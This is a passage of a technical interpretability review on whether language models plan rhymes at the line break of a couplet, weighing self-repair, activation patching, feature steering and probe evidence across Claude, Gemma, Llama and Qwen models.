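This only works if the edit makes the newline a worse match for the query. A vector of zeros or a badly chosen steering vector might well do that. A patch from another couplet probably wouldn't, because it inserts a state that the same heads would normally attend to.

The iterative inference hypothesis that Rushing and Nanda discuss would give a stronger reason to expect compensation at later tokens. Suppose a poem's first line ends in "fright", and an edit shifts the residual stream's prediction for the rhyme from "night" to "appear". If each layer reduces the error in the stream's current prediction, a layer acting at the end of the next line could push it back toward "night". This would count as compensation, and not just re-reading, only if the edit increases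 the contribution from "fright".

The model could also recover through the text it has already written. An edit may change the first few words of line two, but line one is still there, and later words can return to its rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested something close to this in Qwen3 models. The researchers steered the features for the rhyme at the end of line one toward a new rhyme. They then gave the model the words it had written under steering, with the steering switched off, and it finished with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They note that this figure is inflated because they included only couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully.

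So words written under steering often fail to commit the model to the new rhyme. A plan edit is slightly different, because the altered newline usually stays in place while the model writes the whole line. Here, the model had no edit to compensate for once the steering was off.

### Recovery under continuous steering

Experiments with prose give better evidence that models can recover while an edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) put 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, to five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and steered the models toward an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream into many learned features called latents. They added one latent's direction at a single layer on every generated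 token, and tuned the strength until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt for relevance. Llama started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. In 3.8% of all answers, it started over and its last attempt scored higher than its first, which McKenzie and colleagues call Endogenous Steering Resistance (ESR). In one answer about probability, the first attempt discussed standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0. Llama then said it had made a mistake and wrote an explanation that scored 75, though it still included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

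The other four models recovered this way in fewer than 1% of answers. Since they were smaller and most came from another model family, the experiment can't show whether size is the reason. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 answers. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on an autoencoder.

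To find latents involved in the recovery, McKenzie and colleagues then compared answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one, and selected 26 latents whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a cut of 25%, while first attempts scored about the same as before. When they zeroed random latents with similar activity instead, the rate rose slightly to 7.9%.

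The evidence is weaker for new questions. The paper claims that ablation reduced successful recovery by 30–45% on 20 held-out prompts, but its figures for all 26 latents show a drop of about 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%. With roughly 240 answers in each condition, that is 12 recoveries compared with 9. It is also unclear what the latents do, because about half of them were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text.

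A further control suggests that off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that had gone off topic under steering and had the model continue them with the steering switched off. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. With steering still active on the same questions, it started over in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. The model therefore doesn't need to detect steering inside itself to start over, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

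How the model stays on topic after a restart is less clear. For 447 successful recoveries, the researchers gave the steered model a relevant passage as long as the corrected part of its answer and let it continue. The continuations scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 without the passage. The text the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. Relevant text in the recent context thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from internal resistance to the steering vector. Selection may also contribute, since the 447 answers were chosen because their corrections had worked, while the comparison continuations were not selected for success.

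ESR happens later than the Hydra effect. The Hydra effect takes place within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, so later layers can compensate before the model outputs that token. In ESR, the edit first changes the text, and the model then processes that text over many further passes. A second line of verse has about eight tokens, too few to announce a mistake and start again, so any recovery through the text would have to be unannounced.

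The 3.8% figure leaves out silent recovery. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it rated its top-scoring samples 8.2 out of 10 on average, while a human rated them 3.3, so they didn't use it for their quantitative results. We therefore can't use the ESR rate to estimate how often a couplet recovers its original rhyme.

### Why the repair percentages do not carry over to rhymes

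The 70% figure is a share of the direct effect that an ablation removed, and a newline edit has no direct effect on a rhyme several tokens later. If we put zero into Rushing and Nanda's formula for self-repair, we get

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - 0 = \Delta\text{logit}$$

If the edit lowers the logit of "night" by 4, the formula gives −4, which would be interpreted as damage to later components. If later heads cancel the edit completely, the formula gives 0, the same result as for an edit that no later head read. The measure therefore misses the compensation that is supposed to explain fading. We can't express the repair as a percentage of the direct effect either, because the direct effect is zero.

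A related problem is defining the 4-logit drop that the edit "would" have caused in the opening example. For a head at the final position, a researcher can freeze everything else and measure how far the logit falls. After a newline edit, the same method shows no drop at all, because the frozen heads can't carry the change to the end of the line. Some heads have to remain free to transmit the edit, while others stay frozen so that they can't compensate for it. The result then depends on which heads the researcher freezes, and a single head may both transmit the edit and compensate for it, by reading the altered newline while also shifting some of its attention to "fright".

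McGrath and colleagues leave open whether sequence length affects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation and say it is unclear how far the mechanisms they describe extend to the other things heads do.

The limited evidence on indirect contributions suggests weak repair. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early attention layers in Chinchilla 7B had large total effects on the answer but almost no direct effect. If later layers could restore whatever the early layers pass on, the total effects should have been small. Early layers do a lot of general processing, though, so removing one may cause far more damage than changing a planned rhyme. Rushing and Nanda observed anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. Both kinds of head move information between positions, so this also suggests that repair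 of indirect contributions is weak.

### Replacing a signal instead of removing it

Most self-repair experiments remove a signal, whereas a plan edit usually replaces one rhyme with another. This makes backup heads a less likely explanation. A newline state patched in from the "fear" couplet should already include any signal the model writes once it has chosen a rhyme, so backup heads at the newline would have no missing signal to replace.

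Counterweights are a better candidate because Ahmad and colleagues saw them oppose an edit that replaced values with those from the opposite statement, rather than removing them. The neuron in Gemma 2 restored up to 25% of the loss, and in the opening example "night" and "appear" tie at exactly 25%. But the true-or-false experiment also measured everything at one token, so it doesn't show that a counterweight at the end of a line would oppose an edit made at the newline.

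### Repair between token positions

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that changes an internal state at one token and measures how much later tokens compensate. The search did not cover blog or forum posts, so informal results may exist.

In the closest study, *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input text instead of an internal state. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or inserted irrelevant sentences, and studied how five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters could still answer correctly. They also trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. These models had seen only intact sequences in training, but the larger one still got about half its answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

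Garg and Beck traced the recovery by running a corrupted prompt and replacing the states at chosen positions with those from the clean prompt. In the first layer of the larger number model, a replacement at a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as one at an intact position. A few layers later, replacements at intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The five language models followed the same general pattern.

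This shows where the relevant information is at each depth, but not whether the intact positions contributed more because others were damaged. The remaining numbers in a sequence may be enough to work out the rule, in which case no position has to change its contribution. In successful cases, the state at the final position stayed close to its clean version through all the layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, while in failed cases the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The successful runs therefore look more like small disturbances than large errors that the model later corrected. Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged text as a distinct problem from recovery after an internal ablation.

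Copies that existed before the edit can preserve much information, as *Random Attention* (2026) found when deleting stored keys and values to save memory. Each attention head that stores keys and values has its own copy of every token, so a token is lost only if all of them drop it. The model almost never retrieved a fact whose copy survived in just one head, but it could when several heads kept the fact. The researchers also spread a fact's tokens across heads so that no head held two consecutive tokens. The model still retrieved the fact 33% of the time, compared with 39% when the sentence was intact. This recovery needs surviving copies, but it doesn't require any head to increase its contribution in response to the deletion.

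If models had a general tendency to restore the original output, edits to the rhyme word should fade too. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui found that patching the last word of line one redirected the rhyme at a high rate in every layer, whereas patching the newline did almost nothing. Steering produced the same contrast. Both models are also large, and the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that large models compensate less. A general tendency does not readily explain why later layers would undo a patch so thoroughly at the newline but not at the rhyme word. Compensation by later tokens fits the contrast better, because "fright" remains available as a source after a newline patch but not after a patch at "fright" itself. But re-reading predicts the same contrast without requiring any head to respond to the edit.

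## The case that no plan was stored at the edited position

If a model doesn't rely on the newline to choose its rhyme, editing the newline won't redirect that choice. The model can still rhyme by attending to "fright", the last word of line one. It might do so at every token or only when the rhyme is due. A newline edit fades in both cases, but only in the first would the coming rhyme influence the words in the middle of the line.

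### When models consult the rhyme word

Maar and colleagues tested for this lean by taking second lines that a model had written, deleting the first line and the final word, and having the model supply a new ending. For example, a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no earlier line to rhyme with. In all 23 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often words from the other families appeared.

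This counts against a choice made only at the last word. But part of the lean could come from topic rather than sound, since a first line about the night may lead to a second line about light even if the two don't have to rhyme. The lean may also appear late. "Trick" is easy to guess after "enduring every", but the model could have chosen it only a word or two earlier.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examines the timing more closely. The researchers traced which features led Qwen3-14B to follow "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model began the second line with little planning. About halfway through that line, features that represent nearing the end of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend to the end of line one. Features for the sound "-ayed" then became active in line two as well, and stayed active until the model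 wrote "laid". In a minority of couplets, the researchers also found features for one specific word, such as "night" just before the phrase "in the night", which suggests planning a few words ahead.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attended to the last word of line one and to the newline from every token of line two. But the heads made a significant difference to the next word only at some positions, usually toward the end of the line, so attention alone doesn't show when a model uses the rhyme word. Models seem to start using it partway through the line, later than a plan at the newline would require but earlier than a last-moment choice.

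### Three claims tested on small models

Jacopin splits the newline result of Lindsey and colleagues into three claims: that an edit redirects the rhyme only when made at one position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim alone is weak evidence of planning, because an edit right before the rhyme could raise the new word's probability directly, without any plan.

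An earlier result had the same problem. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a single "planning site" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The site was the final token of the prompt, just before the word the model was about to write. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin dropped the name and called the newline causally inert in both models.

The newer tests cover four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. Jacopin took the features from transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. The first tests used four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, injected one for a different rhyme, and repeated the edit at every token of the prompt.

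In 247 of 444 combinations of poem and injected rhyme in Gemma and Llama, an edit at some position raised the injected word's probability more than tenfold over its typical level in that poem. In all 247, the most effective position was the final token of the prompt. Edits at a newline never raised the probability more than 3.3-fold. In one Gemma poem, the probability of "around" was about 0.46 after an edit at the final token and about 0.00000005 after the same edit at any newline.

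Random features also had their largest effect at the final token, though that effect was far smaller. Edits at this position therefore influence the next word most, so their success there is weak evidence of where the model chose the rhyme.

To test the third claim, Jacopin examined every feature that was active at the newlines. A feature counted as plan-like if at least two of the 20 words it promoted most belonged to the rhyme family, or if it pointed closely enough toward the rhyme word itself. In Gemma, none of the active features at the newlines qualified, compared with 0.28% at control positions in the middle of a line. In Llama, 1.02% qualified at the newlines and 2.06% at the control positions. In the Qwen3 models, the newline rates were close to the control rates. The test covered one poem for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme. It could detect only features that promote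 rhyming words, so it would miss a plan in a more abstract form.

### Letting the model write the whole line

If a prompt ends just before the rhyme, the model has nothing to plan. So Jacopin cut the poems off at the newline after line three, made the edit there and had the model write the whole fourth line. The 36 runs produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without any edit.

The edit strongly affected the first word of a line but had little effect after it. The injected word opened 703 of 720 lines in Gemma and 470 of 540 in Llama. Across every model and transcoder in this test, it appeared in 1,545 lines written under the full edit and was the first word in 1,540 of them. In Gemma, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but excluding lines that repeat the injected word removes the increase.

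Jacopin's code reapplied the steering at every new token, so a lifted edit can't explain the fading.

The strength of this null result as evidence depends on how often the models rhyme. Without an edit, Gemma ended about 31% of its lines in the poem's own rhyme, Llama 11% and Qwen3-0.6B 4%. Even if the edit had moved all of Qwen3's rhymes to the new rhyme family, it would have redirected about 4% of the lines, less than the 5% this test could detect. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from Gemma.

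### Replacing the newline's whole state

Injecting features could miss a plan that the model stores in some other form, so Jacopin also tried activation patching. The poems in each pair were identical through line three except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced one poem's newline state with the other's at every layer and had the model write line four. Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work.

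With the patch, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference. Patching one layer at a time redirected 10 lines. The experiment could have detected a redirect rate of 1.4%. Since Gemma ended 28% of its unpatched lines in the right rhyme, a patch that fully transferred a plan should have redirected about 28%.

The two newline states did differ. In the most dissimilar pair, their cosine similarity was 0.925. For vectors of equal length, that makes the difference between them nearly 40% as long as either one. The newline therefore encoded something about the word before it. The patch also changed the text slightly. The word that set the other poem's rhyme opened 33 of the patched lines and only 4 of the unpatched ones.

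If the patch had removed a plan for the original rhyme, that rhyme should have become less common. The model produced it in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without, which is not a reliable difference. As a rough guide, if every line had the same odds of rhyming, losing half a logit of support would have cut the count from 357 to about 245. This result also makes a second copy of the plan at the newline unlikely, at least one that adds to the support from the rhyme word. The estimate is less reliable if the model was already nearly certain of many endings, since a small loss of support would not change those.

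Jacopin also patched in newline states from poems whose third line ended in a word that rhymed with the original. The original rhyme appeared in 114 of 420 lines, compared with 136 without the patch, which was again not a reliable change. Patching a poem with its own newline state changed nothing, as expected.

Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" and avoids the word "refuted". Three readings are possible:

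- Scale: these models may be too small to plan at the newline. By Jacopin's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger.
- A hidden plan: the newline may hold a plan in a form that the transcoders' features don't capture. The patching result removes most of the support for this reading, but only in Gemma 2 2B.
- Improvisation: the models may choose the rhyme when they have to write it. An earlier version of the paper presented this as a finding, and reviewers objected that the evidence didn't go that far.

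Improvisation is the simplest of these, but Jacopin now treats it as an inference from absence. Jacopin's paper takes its two options, planning and improvisation, from Lindsey and colleagues, though a model that re-reads the rhyme word from the middle of the line onward doesn't quite fit either one.

### Rhyme information that the model does not use

Small models that rhyme badly may not plan their rhymes. But Ma and Rui found the same failure in much larger models, including some where the newline contains information about the upcoming rhyme.

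They measured that information with linear probes. A probe takes an internal state $\mathbf{h}$ and assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary:

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Ma and Rui trained the probe's parameters, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$, on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model went on to write, and tested the probe on 200 others. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. Probes at the newline of a couplet, where the rhyme is also about eight tokens away, did far better.

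Some of this information might be present throughout a couplet, so Ma and Rui also compared the newline with the first token of line two. The newline had no clear advantage in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it had one in the largest model of each of those two families and in Gemma-3 models of every size.

They then patched the newline at all layers, using five pairs of first lines and 20 samples for each. The lines in a pair differed only in a last word of similar meaning, such as "grief" and "pain". The prompts also supplied the opening of line two, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not act by changing the first words. The table shows how often the patched lines ended in the new rhyme:

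| Model | Probe advantage at the newline | Redirected by newline patch | Redirected by last-word patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Not clear | 2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3 8B | Not clear | 0% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | 0% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 0% | 90% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B had its rhyme redirected by the newline patch. Three of the Qwen3 models reached 7%, which Ma and Rui treat as noise. Patching the tokens after the newline didn't redirect the rhyme in any model, so the models don't seem to have stored a plan at one of the first words of line two either. With only five pairs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but in the bigger models the difference between the two positions is too large for this to matter.

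Maar and colleagues found much the same with steering. Steering at the last word affected every model, while steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

A probe can predict "night" from the newline even if the model hasn't chosen that word. Ma and Rui point out that the newline may attend to "fright" and pick up information that later tokens don't use. The probe could then learn from its training couplets that a line ending in "fright" is often followed by one ending in "night". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the simpler example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe can predict many of the future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

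A model may also hold information about a later word because that information helps it predict the next one. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis and contrasts it with pre-caching, in which a model prepares information specifically for later tokens. The paper compares ordinary training with myopic training, which removes the incentive to prepare anything for later tokens. The results suggest that small models like GPT-2 do little pre-caching and that larger ones do more.

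*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis in Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The map relied less on pre-cached features than on features that help predict the next token. Both studies concern ordinary text, and couplets may differ. Ma and Rui's probes failed at eight tokens on ordinary text but worked at the newline of a couplet, so something about the couplet leads models to carry rhyme information there. The patching results show that most models don't depend on that information to produce the rhyme.

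A state can also influence the output even when a probe finds little in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both cases in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the states for the parts of the image containing objects, but patching those states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Jacopin's census therefore could not have ruled out a plan at the newline, so the patching experiment in Gemma is more informative.

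### What an all-layer patch can exclude

Patching every layer matters because a model may quickly undo an edit made at a single layer. In an experiment on factual recall, Jacopin made moderate changes to the residual stream and found that the next one or two layers absorbed 81% of the change in Llama 3.2 1B and 92% in Gemma 2 2B. Patching all layers at the newline prevents this. It also replaces every key and value at the newline that later tokens can use, including those from the lowest layers.

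Any recovery then has to happen at later tokens. Let $w$ be the last word of line one, $n$ the newline, and $x'_n$ the state that the patch puts there. A head at token $t$ in line two adds

$$h_t = W_O\left(A_{t,w} W_V x_w + A_{t,n} W_V x'_n + \dots\right)$$

where the dots stand for the other tokens. The first term still carries the original rhyme, because a patch at the newline leaves $x_w$, the state at "fright", unchanged.

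This term could keep the rhyme in place in two ways, only the second of which is active compensation. In plain re-reading, the model takes the rhyme from "fright" in ordinary runs too, and the patch doesn't change how it does so. In compensatory re-reading, the model ordinarily takes the rhyme from the newline, but after the patch, heads put more weight on "fright" (a higher $A_{t,w}$), or later layers respond more strongly to what those heads read.

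The following invented numbers show how much "night" leads "appear" in logits, and how much of the lead comes from each position. They also cover the case of a second copy at "fright":

| Explanation | Unedited: from "fright" | Unedited: from newline | Patched: from "fright" | Patched: from newline | Lead after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-reading | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second copy | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
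| Compensatory re-reading | 1 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 |

"Night" remains the top-scoring word in every row. In the last row, its lead would have been −2 without compensation, and the line would have ended in "appear". Telling the rows apart would require comparing the contribution from "fright" in the patched and unpatched runs, which neither Jacopin nor Ma and Rui report.

The success of last-word patches doesn't rule out a plan stored at the newline. The newline comes after the last word and attends to it, so a patch at "fright" also changes the newline. In Qwen3-32B, both positions therefore pointed to the new rhyme in the test that gave 76%, whereas they conflicted in the test that gave 1%, and the model followed the last word. A model that normally relied on the newline, but switched to the last word after a conflict, could produce both figures.

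Blocking the second line from attending to "fright" would remove the alternative source, but neither Jacopin nor Ma and Rui did this. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, but only in Gemma-3-27B, where newline edits already work. The null results therefore rule out repair at the newline, but later tokens may still have compensated.

Plain re-reading is still the simpler explanation for these models, because later tokens would otherwise have to compensate almost completely for the edit in 13 models from three families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

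*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced circuits in runs without any edit, where the model had nothing to compensate for. Even there, Qwen3-14B looked back to the end of line one for its rhyme. If it read the rhyme from "stayed" itself, it was re-reading the earlier word. But "the end of line one" could also mean the next token, which in Qwen3 combines the comma and the newline. In that case, the model was reading the position that newline edits change.

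## The case that a stored plan can be edited at one position

A newline edit redirects the rhyme in three of the models that researchers have tested: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Later layers could have undone the edit in these models too, but mostly they didn't. This suggests that compensation has a limited effect when there is a plan at the newline to edit.

### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

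Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude arrived at the rhyme "rabbit" and found features for the word active before the second line began, though they had expected improvisation. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, that replaces a model's MLP layers with a network that approximates them using more interpretable features, so that one can follow how some features activate others. The word "it" at the end of line one activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. The newline features then promoted "rabbit" at the last token before the rhyme.

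This trace describes the replacement network, so the researchers checked it by editing Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The edit changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

The "green" edit changed the last word only when the researchers made it at the newline, but this is weaker evidence for a single planning site than it seems. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so at other tokens the edit had nothing to suppress and could act only through the injected "green". The researchers also didn't edit the rhyme-sound features. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues don't analyse the last word of line one, so Claude may take the rhyme from there as well.

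The editing method, constrained patching, also limits which layers can compensate for the edit. It holds everything before a chosen intervention layer at the edited values, so those earlier layers can't respond to the edit, while the layers after it run normally. The result on Claude therefore shows that the later layers didn't undo the edit, but not whether the earlier ones would have.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their network missed some of these features or Claude doesn't always plan. They also present their case studies as examples where the method worked, and estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rabbit couplet is good evidence that an edit to a plan can last, but weaker evidence of how often such edits last.

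### Steering in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues measured success rates on a larger set of couplets. With the help of another model, they wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, using 85 to compute the steering vectors and keeping 20 for testing. For each of 20 pairs of families, they steered every test line toward the other family and sampled 50 second lines, which gave 1,000 couplets per pair for each model.

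Steering at the last word of line one worked in every model, and the new rhyme usually appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. The researchers used whichever layer and position worked best for each model and pair, so these rates are somewhat optimistic. But the edit changed only one layer at one token, and the rest of the model could have restored the original rhyme.

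An edit at the last word may not change a plan, though. It could simply make the model treat "wing" as a word that rhymes with "light", and the model would then retrieve the wrong rhyme from that word again at later tokens. The result does show that a change at one token can last for a whole line.

Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B are the two open models that respond clearly to steering at the newline. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions do so, though they respond slightly less than to steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the rhyme flows from the last word to later tokens without passing through the newline. This second copy of the information would weaken an edit at the newline even if no component responded to the edit.

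They also used sparse autoencoders to compare what the newline contains in different models. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for words that rhyme with "night" was active on those words and again at the newline after line one, but not at the newline after line two, where no further rhyme is due. A similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the same words but not especially active at the newline after them, and steering at the newline doesn't work in Llama.

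The Gemma latent can also steer the model. For a first line ending in "softly weep", Maar and colleagues took the difference between the "-eep" and "-ight" latents and added it at the newline in layer 20. Of 1,000 second lines, 832 ended in the new rhyme, as in "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night". This result comes from only one prompt, and they tuned the strength by hand. Still, it shows that steering at the newline can work without a difference of averages.

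Steering toward a particular word was harder. Maar and colleagues built newline vectors to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, and tested them on 500 samples from one couplet. The vectors changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These models may therefore store a rhyme sound at the newline and determine the word later. Counting only one target word could then miss an edit that changed the rhyme family.

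### Changes to the words before the rhyme

If a model writes toward a planned ending, a successful edit to the plan should also change the words leading up to that ending. To test this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line, turned off the steering, and had the model supply a new ending for each steered second line from its remaining words. These endings belonged to the steered rhyme family about as often as endings supplied for unsteered lines belonged to the original family.

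The same group also changed planned answers to questions. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. When the researchers steered Gemma-3-27B toward the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%.

The changed verb might have caused the changed number, since "is" fits only a single key. To test this, the researchers put "is" in the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The edit must therefore have affected the number by some route other than the verb. This example was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the number in at most 9% of cases across the whole test set.

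### How the edit travels in Gemma 2 9B

We also know roughly how a newline edit in Gemma 2 9B reaches the words of line two. Maar and colleagues steered at the newline in layer 27 and looked for attention heads that read the added vector. They found the two heads that attend to the end of line one throughout line two, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They recorded these heads' outputs at a point in the middle of line two where the steering had a large effect, then inserted them into an unsteered run.

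Each score below is the logit of the continuation that steering favours minus the logit of the ordinary one, so a positive score means the steered continuation has the higher logit.

| Ordinary continuation | Steered continuation | No edit | Two heads patched | Newline steered | Share recovered by the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every trick" | "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 89% |
| "in vain" | "quite sick" | −3.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 59% |
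| "joy will sing" | "golden light" | −14.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 93% |
| "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | −4.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 66% |

The two heads account for most of the effect. MLP layers 30 to 39 then convert the heads' output into predictions of particular words, and patching those layers reproduces nearly the whole effect of steering.

In all four couplets, steering the newline had a larger effect than patching the two heads alone, so the other routes from the newline added to the edit's effect on balance. Some components may still have counteracted it, because each score is a net result and the later layers could respond in both conditions. But if compensation were strong enough to make newline edits fade in this model, we would expect the full edit to have a smaller effect than its two main carriers, not a larger one. The researchers selected these positions because steering mattered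 there, so the table doesn't show how often the edit fails elsewhere.

### Feature steering in Qwen3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports lasting edits in Qwen3, a model family where newline patches don't redirect the rhyme. The researchers tested five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on couplets that each model had already rhymed correctly. At the end of line one, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added the features from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their original strength.

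The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, or up to 60% if a match in the vowel alone counts. The paper compares the 40% with the 14B model's ordinary rhyming rate of 60%. That comparison slightly favors the edit, because the steered couplets were all ones the model had rhymed without it. The paper also doesn't separate the last word from the line break after it, so this result may be closer to last-word steering than to a newline edit.

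To see whether the edit changed the middle of the line, the researchers counted how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. Random sampling also makes lines diverge, so they compared this count with the count for unsteered lines sampled at a temperature of 1. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the line no earlier than sampling did. In the 8B and 14B models, it changed the line earlier than sampling did, even when the model always chose its top-scoring word. The edit's effect on the words in between therefore grows with scale.

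But those changed words did little to lead the model toward the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then had the model finish each one with the steering on. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that steered lines do lead toward the new rhyme. But they tested the lines with no steering and no first line, whereas here the steering was supplying the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording.

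The weak effect of the wording bears on whether edits fade. If the new rhyme is just as likely after the original words, the edit isn't reaching the end of the line mainly through the text, so later tokens must be getting the new rhyme from the model's internal states. An edit at the end of line one can therefore last in Qwen3 without depending on the words it changes.

A related experiment disrupted how Qwen3 models attend back to line one. The researchers identified the five heads whose attention to the end of that line depended most on features that are active near the end of a line of poetry. They redirected this attention to the first token of the text, which carries no rhyme information. All the selected couplets had rhymed before this change, but in the larger models far fewer did afterward, even though the other heads could still read the end of line one. If those heads compensated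 for the loss, they did so only partly.

The same paper also has some evidence that later features can strengthen an edit, which is the opposite of self-repair. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is", and has to write "an" if it is planning to say "accountant". Multiplying the features for the planned word by five made the correct article much more likely in cases where the model had failed to predict "an". When the researchers froze the model's other features so they couldn't respond to the edit, the effect was much weaker, and the edit hurt as often as it helped. In a similar test with Chinese measure words, which depend on the noun that follows them, freezing roughly halved the effect. Both tests measure only the next token, so they don't cover a gap as long as a line of verse.

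### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the position that mattered depended on the layer. Patching the last word of line one worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline started to work and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines ended in the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this shift from the word to the newline a handoff. Patching the comma between the two tokens did almost nothing at any layer.

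The rates at the peak ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of first lines, so the 63% is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Steering supported the same conclusion with more data. Ma and Rui built vectors from 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme families and tested each pair of families on 20 new lines. Steering at the newline redirected 85% to 95% of lines when they applied it at any layer from 30 to 40.

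The handoff also explains a case of fading in this model. If we patch "fright" at layer 35, the edit comes too late, because the newline has already received the original rhyme. If we patch the newline at layer 20, the edit comes too early, because the original rhyme hasn't arrived there yet. Either edit can fail even though every component works as it does in an ordinary run.

Patching the newline at all layers redirected 67% of lines, barely more than the 63% from layer 33 alone. When only layer 33 is patched, the 29 layers above it can still restore the original rhyme at that position, which patching every layer prevents. If those layers were undoing much of the edit, patching them too should have raised the rate by much more than four points. The comparison is imperfect, because Ma and Rui chose layer 33 for having the highest rate, and the all-layer patch also changes what later tokens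 can read from the lower layers. But it makes strong compensation above layer 33 at the newline unlikely. Later tokens could still compensate in both conditions.

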